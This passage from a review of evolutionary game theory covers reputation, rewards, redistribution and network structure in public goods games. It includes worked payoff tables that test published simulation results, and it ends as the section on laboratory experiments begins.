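- The productivity of the pot: in *Reputation-based synergy and discounting mechanism promotes cooperation* (2023), a group whose average score reaches a threshold gets a higher return than a group below it.
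- The amount contributed: a player pays more or less depending on its own score or those of the others.
- The choice of whom to copy: players prefer to imitate neighbours with high scores.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) multiply a player's payoff by a score between 0 and 2 before neighbours compare themselves with that player. A score of 0 makes a rich defector look as if it had earned nothing, which helps cooperation. But in their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator surrounded by defectors has a negative payoff, so a score of 2 doubles its apparent loss.

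### Why rewards start cooperation but do not hold it

Before these lattice models included scores, Hauert (2010) found in *Replicator dynamics of reward & reputation in public goods games* that rewards can stimulate cooperation in groups of any size but, unlike punishment, do not stabilise it.

A calculation that is not Hauert's illustrates the difficulty. It uses the running example of n = 5 and r = 3, with rewarders who contribute to the pot and also pay 0.1 for each of the group's other contributors, who each receive 0.3. A player whose four partners are all rewarders then earns the following.

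| Player | From the pot, after contributing | Rewards received | Rewards paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Contributor who gives no rewards | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Defector | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

Defectors cannot spread here, but contributors who give no rewards can, because they save 0.4. Researchers call them second-order free riders because they pay into the pot but leave others to pay for the incentives. Once they have replaced the rewarders, nobody receives rewards. A contributor then earns 2.0 and a defector 2.4, so defectors take over.

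Punishment has this problem to a lesser degree. When everyone contributes, punishers have nobody to punish and pay nothing, so contributors who never punish have no advantage over them, whereas rewarding costs the most in that case.

In *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds* (Sasaki and Unemi, 2011), rewarders contribute to a common fund instead of rewarding each other directly. The population still moves in a rock-paper-scissors cycle of rewarders, ordinary cooperators and defectors. *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding* (2012) shows one way to break such cycles on a lattice. Players reward cooperation more when defection is rising, so they don't give up payoff to reward others when nearly everybody cooperates anyway.

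Hauert found that reputation is essential for both rewards and punishment, but that combining reward with reputation produced unpredictable oscillations rather than steady cooperation. *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (Pal and Hilbe, 2022) studies the role of reputation in a game where a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 4, and the recipient can then pay 1 to give the donor 3. With probability λ, the donor knows beforehand whether the recipient rewards cooperation. Opportunistic donors cooperate unless they know that the recipient doesn't reward it.

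A recipient who rewards such donors earns 4 − 1 = 3. A recipient who never rewards earns 4 from uninformed donors and nothing from informed ones, or 4(1 − λ) on average. Rewarding therefore earns more if λ is above 1/4, or in general above the cost of the reward divided by the benefit of cooperation. In simulations of 100 players, rewards and cooperation died out when λ was below this threshold and spread when it was above.

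Pal and Hilbe reached similar conclusions for larger groups, so rewards can last if enough people know who gives them. When information is scarce, rewards may still help cooperation start. In *Incentives and Opportunism*, players can both reward and punish. Rewarding helps cooperation emerge but does not last, and the population ends up punishing defectors.

### Taking from low-ranked players

Most lattice models avoid the second-order problem by making the reward part of the rules, so no player can refuse to pay for it. In *Promoting cooperation by reputation-based payoff transfer mechanism in public goods game* (2020), players rank each other by reputation, and part of the payoff of low-ranked players goes to high-ranked ones, with no outside money added. Of the three kinds of transfer ratio in the model, one raised cooperation only slightly and another kept it at a high level. With the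 best settings, nearly everyone cooperated even when the multiplication factor was small. Larger transfers helped in most cases.

A simplified example shows how large a transfer is needed. Suppose a group has three cooperators and two defectors at r = 3, the defectors have the lowest scores, and each defector pays a fraction s of its payoff to the cooperators, who split the total equally.

| Fraction transferred | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | The group earns in total |
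|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 6 |

Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction s equals 1/r, however many cooperators are in the group. If s is larger, cooperators earn more than defectors even in a well-mixed population, where cooperators normally die out. The fraction has to be larger when the pot is less productive. At r = 3 it must exceed a third of the defectors' payoffs, and at r = 1.5 it must exceed two thirds.

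*Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* describes performance pay, a similar reward. Everyone gets an equal share of a fraction α of the pot, and the rest goes to players according to their scores. If all cooperators in a group have the same score and all defectors have a lower one, this gives exactly the payoffs in the table, with s = 1 − α.

The simulations used a lattice of 2,500 players for 3,000 rounds. Cooperation appeared only above r ≈ 3.4 when everyone received equal shares, but above r ≈ 2.0 when 40% of the pot depended on scores. The simple condition gives 2.5 for the second setting, so something besides the bonus must be helping. One candidate is a second reward for reputation, which makes players with above-average scores look richer to neighbours who are deciding whom to copy. Without this second reward, cooperation needed r above 2.7 even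 though half of the pot depended on scores. The figures are approximate because the lattice is only 50 players wide, a quarter of the smallest width that Perc and colleagues recommend.

Appraisal also lowers the payoffs of some players who contribute. The model rescales the scores within each group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and a player at 0 gets no bonus. Near a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator one row behind the border has a score of 0.95, and a cooperator two rows behind it has a score of 1.00. In a group with one player at 0.95 and four at 1.00, with r = 3 and 40% of the pot paid by score, all five contribute the same, but the lower-scored player earns 0.8 and the others earn 2.3 each.

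### Paying less for a good name

A high score can also lower what a player has to contribute. In He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The interplay between reputation and heterogeneous investment enhances cooperation*, each player has a separate reputation in each of its five groups, and a cooperator contributes

(1 − own reputation / total reputation of the group)^β

With β = 0, everyone contributes 1. With β = 1, if one cooperator has a reputation of 60 and the other four group members have 10 each, the first contributes 0.4 and the others contribute 0.9 each.

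Reputation in turn depends on contributions. A defector's reputation falls by 1 each round, while a cooperator's rises by its share of the group's contributions, raised to a power α between 0 and 1. If all five players contribute equally and α = 1, each gains 0.2, so a player must cooperate for five rounds to make up for one defection.

In simulations of 10,000 players, cooperation increased with both α and β, most clearly at intermediate multiplication factors such as 3.8. He, Wang and colleagues call the effect marginal. They explain that cooperators contribute more to groups whose other members have good reputations, but that doing so raises their own reputation and lowers what they contribute next time.

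The player who contributes 0.4 also does some harm. Its group puts in 4.0 and each member receives 0.8r. Without that player, the other four would put in 3.6 and receive 0.9r each. Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017) showed in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games* that a contributor lowers the others' returns, compared with staying away, whenever it contributes less than their average contribution. Such a player is a cooperator by strategy but acts like a defector in that group.

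Meloni and colleagues modelled rewards that depend on payoff instead of reputation. Players put more money into the groups that had paid them best in the previous round. Cooperation survived at lower multiplication factors than with equal contributions, but about 20% of the groups ended up producing 80% of the payoff. With equal contributions, nearly 70% of the groups produced that share.

In Ding and colleagues' model, a cooperator contributes 1 to a group only if at least T of the other members have a reputation at least as high as its own. Cooperators began to spread at r ≈ 3.9 when T was 0, meaning they always contributed, and at r ≈ 1.7 when T was 4.

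This improvement is smaller than it looks, because Ding and colleagues count every player with the cooperative strategy as a cooperator, even those who don't contribute. At T = 4, a cooperator contributes only if nobody in its group has a lower reputation. At T = 5, no group of five can meet the condition, so nobody contributes, yet about half of the players still count as cooperators.

### Whose reputation does the score measure?

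The models so far assume that a score reflects its owner's conduct. In He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation*, it also reflects the neighbourhood. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the update is

new score = α × own score + (1 − α) × neighbours' average ± δ

with plus for cooperators and minus for defectors. The main simulations use α = 0.5 and δ = 5.

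A lone defector whose four neighbours all have 100 points ends up with a score of 90, since 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 90. Its neighbours stay at 100. A lone cooperator whose neighbours have no points ends up with a score of 10. At these settings, a player's position affects its score far more than its behaviour does.

In this model, the multiplication factor of a group rises with the reputation score of the player at its centre, from 2 for a score of 0 to 4 for a score of 100. Players are also more likely to compare themselves with neighbours who have high scores. If one neighbour has 100 points and the other three have none, a player chooses the first with a probability of 71% instead of 25%.

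Under these settings, cooperators first shrank to a few small clusters, which then spread until they dominated the lattice. Part of this success comes from a higher multiplication factor, because a population of reputable cooperators plays at r = 4, above the 3.74 that cooperators need on an ordinary lattice at intermediate noise. When He, Li and colleagues removed the reputation bonus and left r at 2, cooperation collapsed, even though players still preferred to copy neighbours with high scores.

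The appraisal scores also depend on location. A cooperator's score in a round is the average share of cooperators in the groups centred on its neighbours, and a defector's is minus the average share of defectors. A cooperator deep inside a cluster of cooperators gains 1 point per round, while a lone cooperator among defectors gains only 0.2. A lone defector among cooperators loses 0.2 per round, so its reputation takes 100 rounds to fall from 20 to 0, compared with 20 rounds for a defector among other defectors.

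According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, whether investing in a good reputation is worthwhile depends partly on how reliably scores reach others and how well they signal cooperation. The lattice models assume that scores reach everyone without error. Both the appraisal paper and He, Li and colleagues leave random errors in the scores to future work, so their thresholds describe a best case. Pal and Hilbe's condition suggests how large the effect of unreliable scores could be, since rewards disappeared altogether when λ was too low.

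### Early leaders

Reputation scores respond to conduct with a delay, and this protects players who got ahead early, as success-driven shares do.

Under the simplified transfer with s = 1/3, five contributors at r = 3 each earn 2 from the game. In this example, three have long contributed and have scores of 20, while two have just started and have scores near 0. The two newcomers give up 0.67 each and keep 1.33, and the three leaders end up with 2.44 each. If one newcomer goes back to defecting, it earns 2.4 from the game and keeps 1.6 after the transfer. As long as its rank stays low, it earns about 0.27 less per round by contributing than by defecting.

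With the usual limit of 20 on reputation scores, a newcomer catches up with the leaders after 20 rounds. Without a limit, it can't catch up as long as the leaders keep contributing, because both scores rise at the same rate. So the limit, which modellers introduce to keep scores from growing indefinitely, also determines how long an early lead lasts.

A leader can stop contributing and still collect rewards. If its reputation score falls from 20 by 1 per round while a contributing newcomer's rises from 0 by 1 per round, the two are level only after ten rounds. Until then, the defector outranks the contributor and may receive part of the contributor's payoff. Rules that sharply reduce reputation after defection shorten this period.

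Copying makes the newcomers' problem harder, because a defector who imitates a successful neighbour takes over its strategy but not its reputation score, and so does not immediately earn as much. But a lead based on payoff has no comparable safeguard, because nothing a defector does to get rich counts against it.

### Giving to the poor instead

Some models support the players who earn least, without using a reputation score. In *Resolving public goods dilemma by giving the poor more support* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2019), one parameter controls whether redistribution narrows or widens the gap between rich and poor. Narrowing it maintained cooperation, while widening it destroyed the groups of cooperators. Within a single group, the cooperators are the poor, since each earns 1 less than each defector, so giving to the poor can move money in the same direction as rewarding good reputations.

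*Effects of income redistribution on the evolution of cooperation* (Pei, Wang and Du, 2016) compares redistribution within groups to redistribution across the whole population. In the local version, players in each group pay a fraction p of any positive income into a fund, which the group then divides equally. This reduces the defector's lead within the group from 1 to 1 − p. Cooperation increased steadily with p, and with p = 1 everyone cooperated even at r = 1.75. In the global version, the whole population shares one fund, and a larger p reduced cooperation at intermediate values of r.

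This is because, at a straight border between cooperators and defectors with r = 3, local and global sharing have opposite effects on the border cooperator's lead over the defector facing it.

| Redistribution | The border cooperator's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| All income shared within each group | 3.8 |
| Half of all income shared across the population | 0.8 |

Local sharing removes payoff differences within groups, where defectors earn more, but keeps the differences between groups, where cooperators benefit from being near each other. Global sharing shrinks both kinds of difference. It brings the payoffs of any two players who pay into the fund closer together, so copying becomes more random, as if the noise K had risen to K/(1 − p).

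### Does the mechanism "promote cooperation"?

Several of these papers use that phrase in their titles, and their simulations support it in the narrow sense that more players cooperate or that cooperators survive at a lower r. The phrase does not cover who bears the cost or how much the population earns. The next table compares the total payoff of a group of five at r = 3 when everyone cooperates and has the highest possible score. The figures for lower contributions use β = 1, and those for the more productive pot add 2 to the multiplication factor.

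| What reputation does | Who pays | The group earns in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal shares) | – | 10 |
| Transfers payoff from low to high ranks | Low-ranked players | 10 |
| Gives a larger share of the pot | Defectors and lower-scored cooperators | 10 |
| Lowers a player's contribution | The whole group, through a smaller pot | 8 |
| Makes the pot more productive | Nobody | 20 |

Transfers and appraisal create no payoff themselves, so they raise the total only if they bring in more contributors. Because each contribution adds r − 1 to the total, cooperation at a lower threshold brings smaller gains. A group of five cooperators earns 5 at r = 2, compared with 10 at r = 3.

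Under He, Wang and colleagues' rule with β = 1, five cooperators together contribute 4 instead of 5, whatever their scores, and lose a fifth of their total payoff. A small increase in the number of cooperators may not make up for this loss. Under He, Li and colleagues' rule, the group earns twice as much, but only because reputation makes contributions more valuable in the model. This may be realistic for a team that works better because its members trust each other, but it is an assumption about productivity, not a result about rewards. Pal and Hilbe's rewards also create value, since the recipient pays 1 to give the donor 3.

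If an outside institution pays for the reward, the total payoff should count that cost too. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, counted it in a prisoner's dilemma among 50 players in a well-mixed population, without reputation scores. When the institution spent 1 for every 0.7 that reached a cooperator, total payoff was highest at a reward of about 1.2, where only about half of the players cooperated. Larger rewards increased cooperation but lowered the total. If everyone cooperates at a reward of 1.2, the institution spends about 0.5 more per player than the player receives, which is half of what each player gains from mutual cooperation.

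Punishment that cost 1 for every 3 it took from a defector did best at about 80% cooperation. When players paid for the incentives themselves, punishment usually produced more cooperation than rewards, but rewards usually produced a higher total payoff.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) extends this kind of accounting to the public goods game in well-mixed populations and notes that models of outside incentives largely overlook total payoff. For rewards that depend on reputation, the accounting would also have to include the cost of keeping reputation scores, which the lattice models set to zero.

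## How network structure changes the results

Most of the simulations described so far, including Perc's success-driven game, give every player the same number of links. Modellers usually study hubs using scale-free networks, in which the number of links per player follows a power law. They build these by preferential attachment, adding players one at a time and linking each newcomer to two existing players.

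Hubs play in more groups, so their gains and losses are larger, and others copy them more often. Under the usual rule, each player compares itself with one random neighbour per round. On a square lattice, an average of one neighbour per round compares itself with a given player. For a hub whose ten neighbours have two links each, the average is five.

### What a hub pays

Francisco Santos, Marta Santos and Jorge Pacheco published the standard study of hubs in the public goods game in 2008. Each player was at the centre of one group, as on a lattice. Players copied only neighbours with higher total payoffs, and were more likely to do so when the difference was larger.

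The study compared a scheme in which cooperators pay the full cost of 1 in every group with one in which they split a single cost of 1 equally among their groups. A cooperator with ten links belongs to 11 groups, so it pays 11 per round under the first scheme and 1 per round, or 1/11 per group, under the second. The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) recommends the second scheme for finite resources, such as a fixed budget that a person divides among several projects.

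When cooperators split one fixed contribution among their groups, cooperation on heterogeneous networks survived once the multiplication factor r reached 0.3 times the average group size, or 1.5 for groups of five. According to Perc and colleagues, this is less than half the value lattices require. Cooperators took over the whole population at values of r where none survive on regular networks. When cooperators contributed the full amount to every group, heterogeneous networks helped cooperation much less.

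A small example shows where the difference comes from. A hub is linked to ten leaves, which are players with no other links, and r = 1.5. The hub's own group has 11 members and each leaf's group has two, so in every group a player's own contribution returns less to them than they put in. The table shows what a cooperating hub earns as more leaves cooperate.

| Cooperating leaves | Full cost in every group: hub | Full cost in every group: each defecting leaf | One cost split over all groups: hub | One cost split over all groups: each defecting leaf |
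|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 4.1 | – |

With full costs, the hub earns more than its defecting leaves only if at least six leaves cooperate. With a split cost, two are enough. Whatever the leaves do, the hub earns 3.36 less by cooperating than by defecting under full costs, and 0.31 less under a split cost. For a leaf, the losses are 1.11 and 0.56. Under full costs, cooperating therefore reduces the hub's earnings more than a leaf's, while under a split cost it reduces them less.

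A defecting hub with ten cooperating leaves earns 8.9 with full costs and 4.4 with a split cost, but it earns nothing once the leaves have copied it. A cooperating hub, by contrast, earns more with every leaf that copies it.

*Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) analyzes the same contest in two-player games, with two linked hubs, one cooperating and one defecting. The cooperating hub can convert defecting leaves more easily than it can convert the other hub, so the leaves change first. The defecting hub then has fewer cooperators to exploit and becomes vulnerable too. More links make it easier for a cooperating hub to get ahead with a split cost, but harder with full costs.

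In simulations of 1,000 players with full costs, cooperation could hardly survive once players had more than ten links on average. With a split cost, it survived up to about four times as many links. Pacheco and colleagues also calculated whether cooperation tends to grow or shrink at each level of cooperation. On scale-free networks with full costs, the prisoner's dilemma behaved like a coordination game, in which cooperators win once they exceed a critical share of the population. With a split cost, this critical share was below 1%.

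Pacheco and colleagues compare a hub to a celebrity who gives to a charity on television, where viewers copy the act of giving but not the amount. *Seeking the roots of collective cooperation* (2008), a university press release about the 2008 study, says that cooperation does best when the act of giving matters more than the amount, and that real life lies somewhere between the two cost schemes. The gains are unequal. In the example, a hub whose ten leaves all cooperate earns 5.5 with full costs, while each leaf earns 1. A theoretical study in *Nature* by the biologist Plotkin and colleagues found that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected people more, according to Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site. Plotkin adds that a way of dividing collective gains can increase cooperation precisely because it concentrates wealth.

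### How robust is the advantage of hubs?

Later work has found several conditions under which hubs stop helping cooperation, and one is longer runs. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, repeated the 2008 set-up with 1,000 players, four links each on average and full costs, but let runs last up to ten million rounds. The advantage of scale-free networks over a ring, where each player has links to the two nearest players on either side, tended to disappear. At r = 3, runs on both networks ended either in total defection or in a high level of cooperation. From r = 4, cooperators took over the scale-free network completely and the ring almost completely, where a few isolated defectors survived.

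Manfredi and colleagues then added conformity. In their model, a player copies a neighbour with probability

α × (payoff term) + (1 − α) × (share of the player's neighbourhood that uses the neighbour's strategy)

The payoff term is zero unless the neighbour is richer, so without conformity, a cooperating hub that is richer than all ten of its neighbours never switches. If seven of those neighbours defect, 7 of the 11 players in the neighbourhood are defectors, because the neighbourhood includes the hub itself. With α = 0.5, the hub looks at a defector 70% of the time and then copies it with a probability of 0.5 × 7/11 = 32%, so it has a 22% chance of switching in every round.

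When α varied evenly between 0 and 1 across players, cooperation on the scale-free network fell well below its previous level at r = 3 and recovered fully only at r = 5. With very strong conformity, about half of the runs ended in full cooperation at any r from 3 upwards. On the ring, conformity helped cooperators because it converted the isolated defectors. On a small-world network (a ring with 5% of its links rewired at random), conformity barely changed the average level of cooperation.

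A more basic problem is that the 2008 model groups each person with all their contacts, so someone with 100 contacts has to belong to a group of 101. People usually work in groups of similar size however many contacts they have. Perc and colleagues give the example of six people who work together in four groups. Applying the 2008 method to a record of who has worked with whom produces six groups, one of which contains everybody. On a real network of scientific co-authors, simulations that kept the actual groups produced more cooperation than simulations that rebuilt groups from the links.

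Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez (2011), in *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities*, gave all groups the same size, between three and five, and varied only how many groups each of 5,000 players joined. They compared an even network, where most players joined a similar number of groups, with an unequal one, where a few players joined very many.

| Rule for copying | Full cost in every group | One cost split over all groups |
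|---|---|---|
| Copy a random partner if it is richer | Cooperation starts at about r = 0.5 times the group size on both networks, then rises faster on the even one | Starts at about 0.2 on the unequal network and 0.5 on the even one, but in groups of four or five the even network has more cooperation at high r |
| Copy a partner with a probability proportional to its payoff | No difference | Starts somewhat earlier on the unequal network |
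| Always copy the richest partner | Starts together; the even network reaches full cooperation sooner | Starts much earlier on the unequal network, but the even one reaches full cooperation much sooner |

With full costs, hubs lose their advantage when groups are equal in size. The hub-and-leaves example suggests why. The hub gets back 69% of what it contributes because ten of its 11 groups are pairs, while a leaf gets back only 44% because half of its contributions go to the large group. If all groups had m members, everyone would get back the same fraction, r/m. In the 2008 model, hubs have an advantage partly because they belong to many small groups.

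The effect of a scale-free network also depends on which players the hubs are linked to. Both reviews report that the network's benefit can disappear if players with many links connect mainly to each other. Perc and colleagues add that cooperation starts at a lower r when hubs connect mainly to players with few links. But the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that in two-player games, cooperation is most common on hubs and collapses if the links between them are removed. A cooperating hub apparently needs both neighbors with few links that imitate it and a link to other hubs that it can convert to cooperation.

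### A condition for any network

Simulations can only test networks one by one. Wang and Su (2024), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, derived a condition that covers every network whose links are all equally strong. Cooperators pay the full cost in each group, and players compare their average payoff per group instead of their total, so a hub isn't richer just because it plays more often. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator at a random place takes over with a probability above 1/N. When players compare themselves with one random neighbour at a time, this happens if

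r > (sum of τ over all linked pairs) / (sum of Υ over all linked pairs)

with each pair counted once in each direction.

The quantity τ is the average number of steps that two random walkers starting at the two players take to meet, if at each step one of them, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour. When selection is very weak, players copy almost at random, so tracing a player's strategy back through the players it was copied from gives a random walk across the network. If two such walks soon meet, the two players got their strategy from the same source and probably still agree, so τ is large for pairs that often disagree. Υ measures how far the contributions that reach the first player come from people who resemble it more than they resemble the second. A computer can find τ and Υ by solving a set of linear equations.

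The condition is exact only in the limit where payoffs barely affect who copies whom. Wang and Su also simulated somewhat stronger selection and got qualitatively the same results. But the condition doesn't apply to the models in which players nearly always copy the richer neighbour.

A star, a single hub with leaves, is simple enough to work out by hand. With ten leaves, walkers starting at the hub and a leaf meet after 2.64 steps on average. Υ is 1.56 from the hub's side of a link and −0.41 from the leaf's side. All the links are alike, so the condition becomes

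r > (2.64 + 2.64) / (1.56 − 0.41) ≈ 4.6

As the number of leaves grows, the threshold falls to 4. Wang and Su explain this value with another updating rule, in which a random player gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to pass on theirs. Under this rule, a leaf always takes the hub's strategy, and the leaves compete to replace the hub's. All leaves receive the same amount from the hub's pot, so their payoffs differ only through their contributions and their own groups of two. A cooperating leaf contributes 1 to each of its two groups and gets back an extra r/2 from its own group, so it does better than a defecting leaf if r/2 > 2, which means r > 4.

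Wang and Su present the star as particularly good for cooperation. But at r = 4.6 there is no dilemma, because in a star with ten leaves, a leaf gets back more than it contributes from r = 3.4, and the hub does from r = 2.2. Players who calculated their own interest would cooperate at lower values of r than players who copy their neighbours. Wang and Su acknowledge that evolution can hold back cooperation that rational players would choose.

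Joining the hubs of several stars does overcome a real dilemma. For two large stars, the threshold value of r for cooperation falls to 2.67 when players compare themselves with one neighbour, and to 1.82 when neighbours compete for a vacant place. At r = 1.82, selection favours cooperation even though neither hubs nor leaves get back what they contribute. Under the second rule, any r above 1 is enough if players compare total payoffs instead of averages. This is probably the same process as in Pacheco and colleagues' analysis. Each hub's strategy spreads through its own star, and a hub surrounded by cooperators then earns more than one surrounded by defectors.

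Wang and Su also calculated the threshold for all 12,111 possible networks of three to eight players. About 99% had a positive threshold of 30 or less, and only fully connected networks ruled out cooperation. A threshold of 30 is a weak standard because no group in these networks has more than eight members, so once r exceeds 8, players get back more from their own contribution than they put in. The same problem affects the results for four real networks, two of them human, where the thresholds were 1.4 to 2.3 times the average number of links. Among 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, who have 7.25 links on average, cooperation would need an r of at least 13, although the average group has only about eight members.

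On random networks of 100 players, concentrating the links on fewer players first lowered the threshold slightly and then raised it. Wang and Su also simulated one small-world, one random and one scale-free network with about four links per player, and the scale-free network was the worst for cooperation. This does not contradict the 2008 result, because hubs here contribute in full and their extra games do not raise the payoff that others compare.

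### Cumulative advantage on unequal networks

Most work on the Matthew effect in public goods games, including Wang's comparison of success within and across groups, uses networks where everyone has the same number of links. In *Cumulative advantage is a double-edge sword for cooperation*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) also studied networks where some players have more links than others. In their model, players who earn a high payoff in one round receive a larger allocation in the next.

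Individual wealth became irreversibly polarised. This made moderate levels of cooperation more common, which Hu and colleagues suggest helps explain why prosocial and antisocial behaviour so often coexist. A permanently rich player rarely meets a neighbour worth copying, so it keeps its strategy, and its poorer neighbours tend to adopt it. Patches of both strategies can therefore survive. Perc's model with fixed random shares behaved similarly when the shares were extremely unequal.

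On heterogeneous networks, wealth could become less polarised, but there was also less cooperation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the common view that these networks promote cooperation needs rethinking.

The hub-and-leaves example gives a likely reason. We can compare three ways of dividing each pot, keeping r = 1.5 and full costs. In the third, shares follow the exponential rule of Wang's model, applied here to each player's total payoff from a first round with equal shares.

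| What a player's share depends on | Cooperating hub, all ten leaves defect | Defecting hub, five of ten leaves cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal shares) | −3.4 | 4.4 |
| Number of links | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| Payoff in the previous round | −10.8 | 14.0 |

A cooperating hub earns a high payoff only after its leaves start to cooperate. Until then it has the lowest payoff in its neighbourhood, and a rule that rewards past payoffs lowers its payoff further. A defecting hub earns a high payoff from the start, and the same rule raises it further, so the leaves and any neighbouring hubs are more likely to copy it.

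This would also limit the polarisation of wealth, because the defecting hub's income comes entirely from cooperating leaves. Once the leaves have copied the hub, nobody produces anything, so the hub earns nothing and the wealth gap cannot keep growing.

The effect of giving hubs a larger share therefore depends on why they get it. Perc and colleagues review models in which shares depend on the number of links, and cooperation does best in these models when players with the most links receive the most. In the table, this rule lets a hub profit from cooperating before any leaf cooperates. The rule also enriches a defecting hub, but that hub loses its income as the leaves copy its defection, while a cooperating hub keeps its income. In the same models, cooperation suffers if hubs also have to contribute more than others, and benefits if players with few links contribute the most.

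### Jokers in linked populations

In the joker models described so far, a single well-mixed population cycles through cooperators, defectors and jokers. Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues linked many such populations into a network in *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents* (2016). Each node holds a whole population that plays the public goods game with mutation.

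The network settled into one of two patterns. In the first, all populations cycled in step, with regular bursts of cooperation. In the second, called a chimera state, the network split into clusters, some of which cycled in step while others had bursts of cooperation at irregular times. The switch between the two patterns was abrupt, and the number of clusters depended on the game's settings and the network's structure.

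Whether the populations cycle in step could matter a great deal to anyone who depends on the public good. Suppose there are 20 linked populations, and cooperators are in the majority in each for a tenth of its cycle, as in the earlier rough calculation for a mutation rate of 0.001. If the populations move in step, there is no cooperation in any of them 90% of the time. If each follows its own timing, two are cooperating on average, and all 20 fail to cooperate at once only 12% of the time. The average amount of cooperation is the same in both cases, assuming that the links do not change the cycle itself.

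These results extend the joker effect to networks of populations. They do not show what happens when individual players have unequal numbers of links, so it is still unknown whether a joker on a hub would speed up the return of cooperation or do more damage.

### Where committed cooperators have most influence

In *Awareness in collective decision-making*, the 15 committed players who spread cooperation by sharing their opinion were the most central in their network. The article also compares network positions directly in a coordination game, in which players benefit from matching their neighbours. The game is played on a network of 84 people reconstructed from real interactions. When the two options are equally good, a player switches to the new one once more than half of its neighbours have adopted it.

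Sixteen people, 19% of the network, were committed to the new behaviour. Everyone eventually adopted it when these people held the most central positions, but only a few others did when they held the least central ones. Centrality here means eigenvector centrality, which is high for players whose neighbours are also central. Finding the best positions is computationally very hard in general, though good approximations exist. The article also warns that placing committed people in a real network raises ethical problems, because it means controlling some people and manipulating their connections.

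In a coordination game, a well-placed minority can move the population from one stable outcome to another. The linear public goods game has only one stable outcome, so the 15 central players also had to spread an opinion.

When players copy successful neighbours, however, the hub-and-leaves example suggests that a committed cooperator's position and costs both matter. If a committed hub pays the full cost in every group, it starts to attract its leaves once six of them cooperate for some other reason. If it splits one cost across its groups, two are enough. An ordinary hub would probably have switched to defection before then. Committed cooperators scattered over a square lattice can do harm by supporting the defectors next to them, so a few on hubs might achieve more than many in random places. Nobody appears to have tested this for the public goods game with both cost schemes.

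Tunstall's model shows how the number of links changes the influence of zealots who promote a weaker opinion. If 30% of the people are zealots and F, the factor that makes others less likely to adopt their opinion, is 0.3, the opinion's total share reaches 43% when everyone is linked to everyone else. Tunstall's equations give 76% when people have only 1.4 links on average. The model is not a game, because nobody earns a payoff, and it places the zealots at random, so it doesn't show the effect of putting them at hubs.

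In such a sparse network, the people between the zealots form small, separate clusters. In a cluster linked to a zealot, only the zealot never changes their mind, so everyone eventually adopts the zealot's opinion, however weak it is. That opinion never reaches clusters without such a link. With more links, people have more contacts who hold the stronger opinion, so the stronger opinion persists.

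### Which results survive a change of network

The table lists the main results that depend on the choice of network. Several come from only one kind of network, and others reverse when the network changes.

| Mechanism | Network tested | Result | Did it survive a change of network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs that pay the full cost in every group | Scale-free, ring, and networks with equal group sizes | Small advantage for cooperators | No. It tended to disappear in the long runs of Manfredi and colleagues and when Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues made groups equal in size |
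| Hubs that split one cost | The same types, except for the long runs | Cooperation starts at a much lower r | Partly. The early start survived equal group sizes, but full cooperation became harder to reach |
| Weak selection, full costs, average payoffs (Wang and Su) | All networks of three to eight players, and larger ones | A threshold for r exists on all but fully connected networks | Yes, but the threshold is often so high that contributing already pays |
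| Share factors that grow with each copy (Perc) | Square lattice, triangular lattice, random regular graph | Cooperators survive at a lower r, and a few defectors persist at a high r | Yes for survival at a lower r, but every player had the same number of links |
| Success within or across groups (Wang) | Square lattice | Helps at some values of r and harms at others | Untested |
| Larger allocations after high payoffs (Hu and colleagues) | Spatial and heterogeneous networks | Polarised wealth and moderate cooperation | No. Heterogeneous networks limited polarisation and reduced cooperation |
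| Conformity (Manfredi and colleagues) | Ring, small-world, scale-free | Helps cooperators on the ring | No. It had almost no effect on the small-world network and did harm on the scale-free one |
| Jokers (Kouvaris and colleagues) | Linked populations | Bursts of cooperation, in step or split into clusters | The bursts did, but their timing depended on the network |
| Committed minority in a coordination game | One network of 84 people | Central positions convert everyone, peripheral ones only a few | Untested |
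| Zealots for a weak opinion, not a game (Tunstall) | Random networks with few or many links | Zealots raise their opinion's share | Yes, but the size of the effect depended strongly on the number of links |

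## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the models described so far assume that players copy whoever earns more and that cooperators contribute regardless of what the rest of the group does. In experiments with paid volunteers, neither assumption describes most people well.

### How many people cooperate unconditionally

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced the standard way of sorting people into types. Before a public goods game, each participant fills in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. A free rider enters zero every time. A conditional cooperator enters more when the others give more, and an unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount whatever the others give. About half of the original participants were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders.

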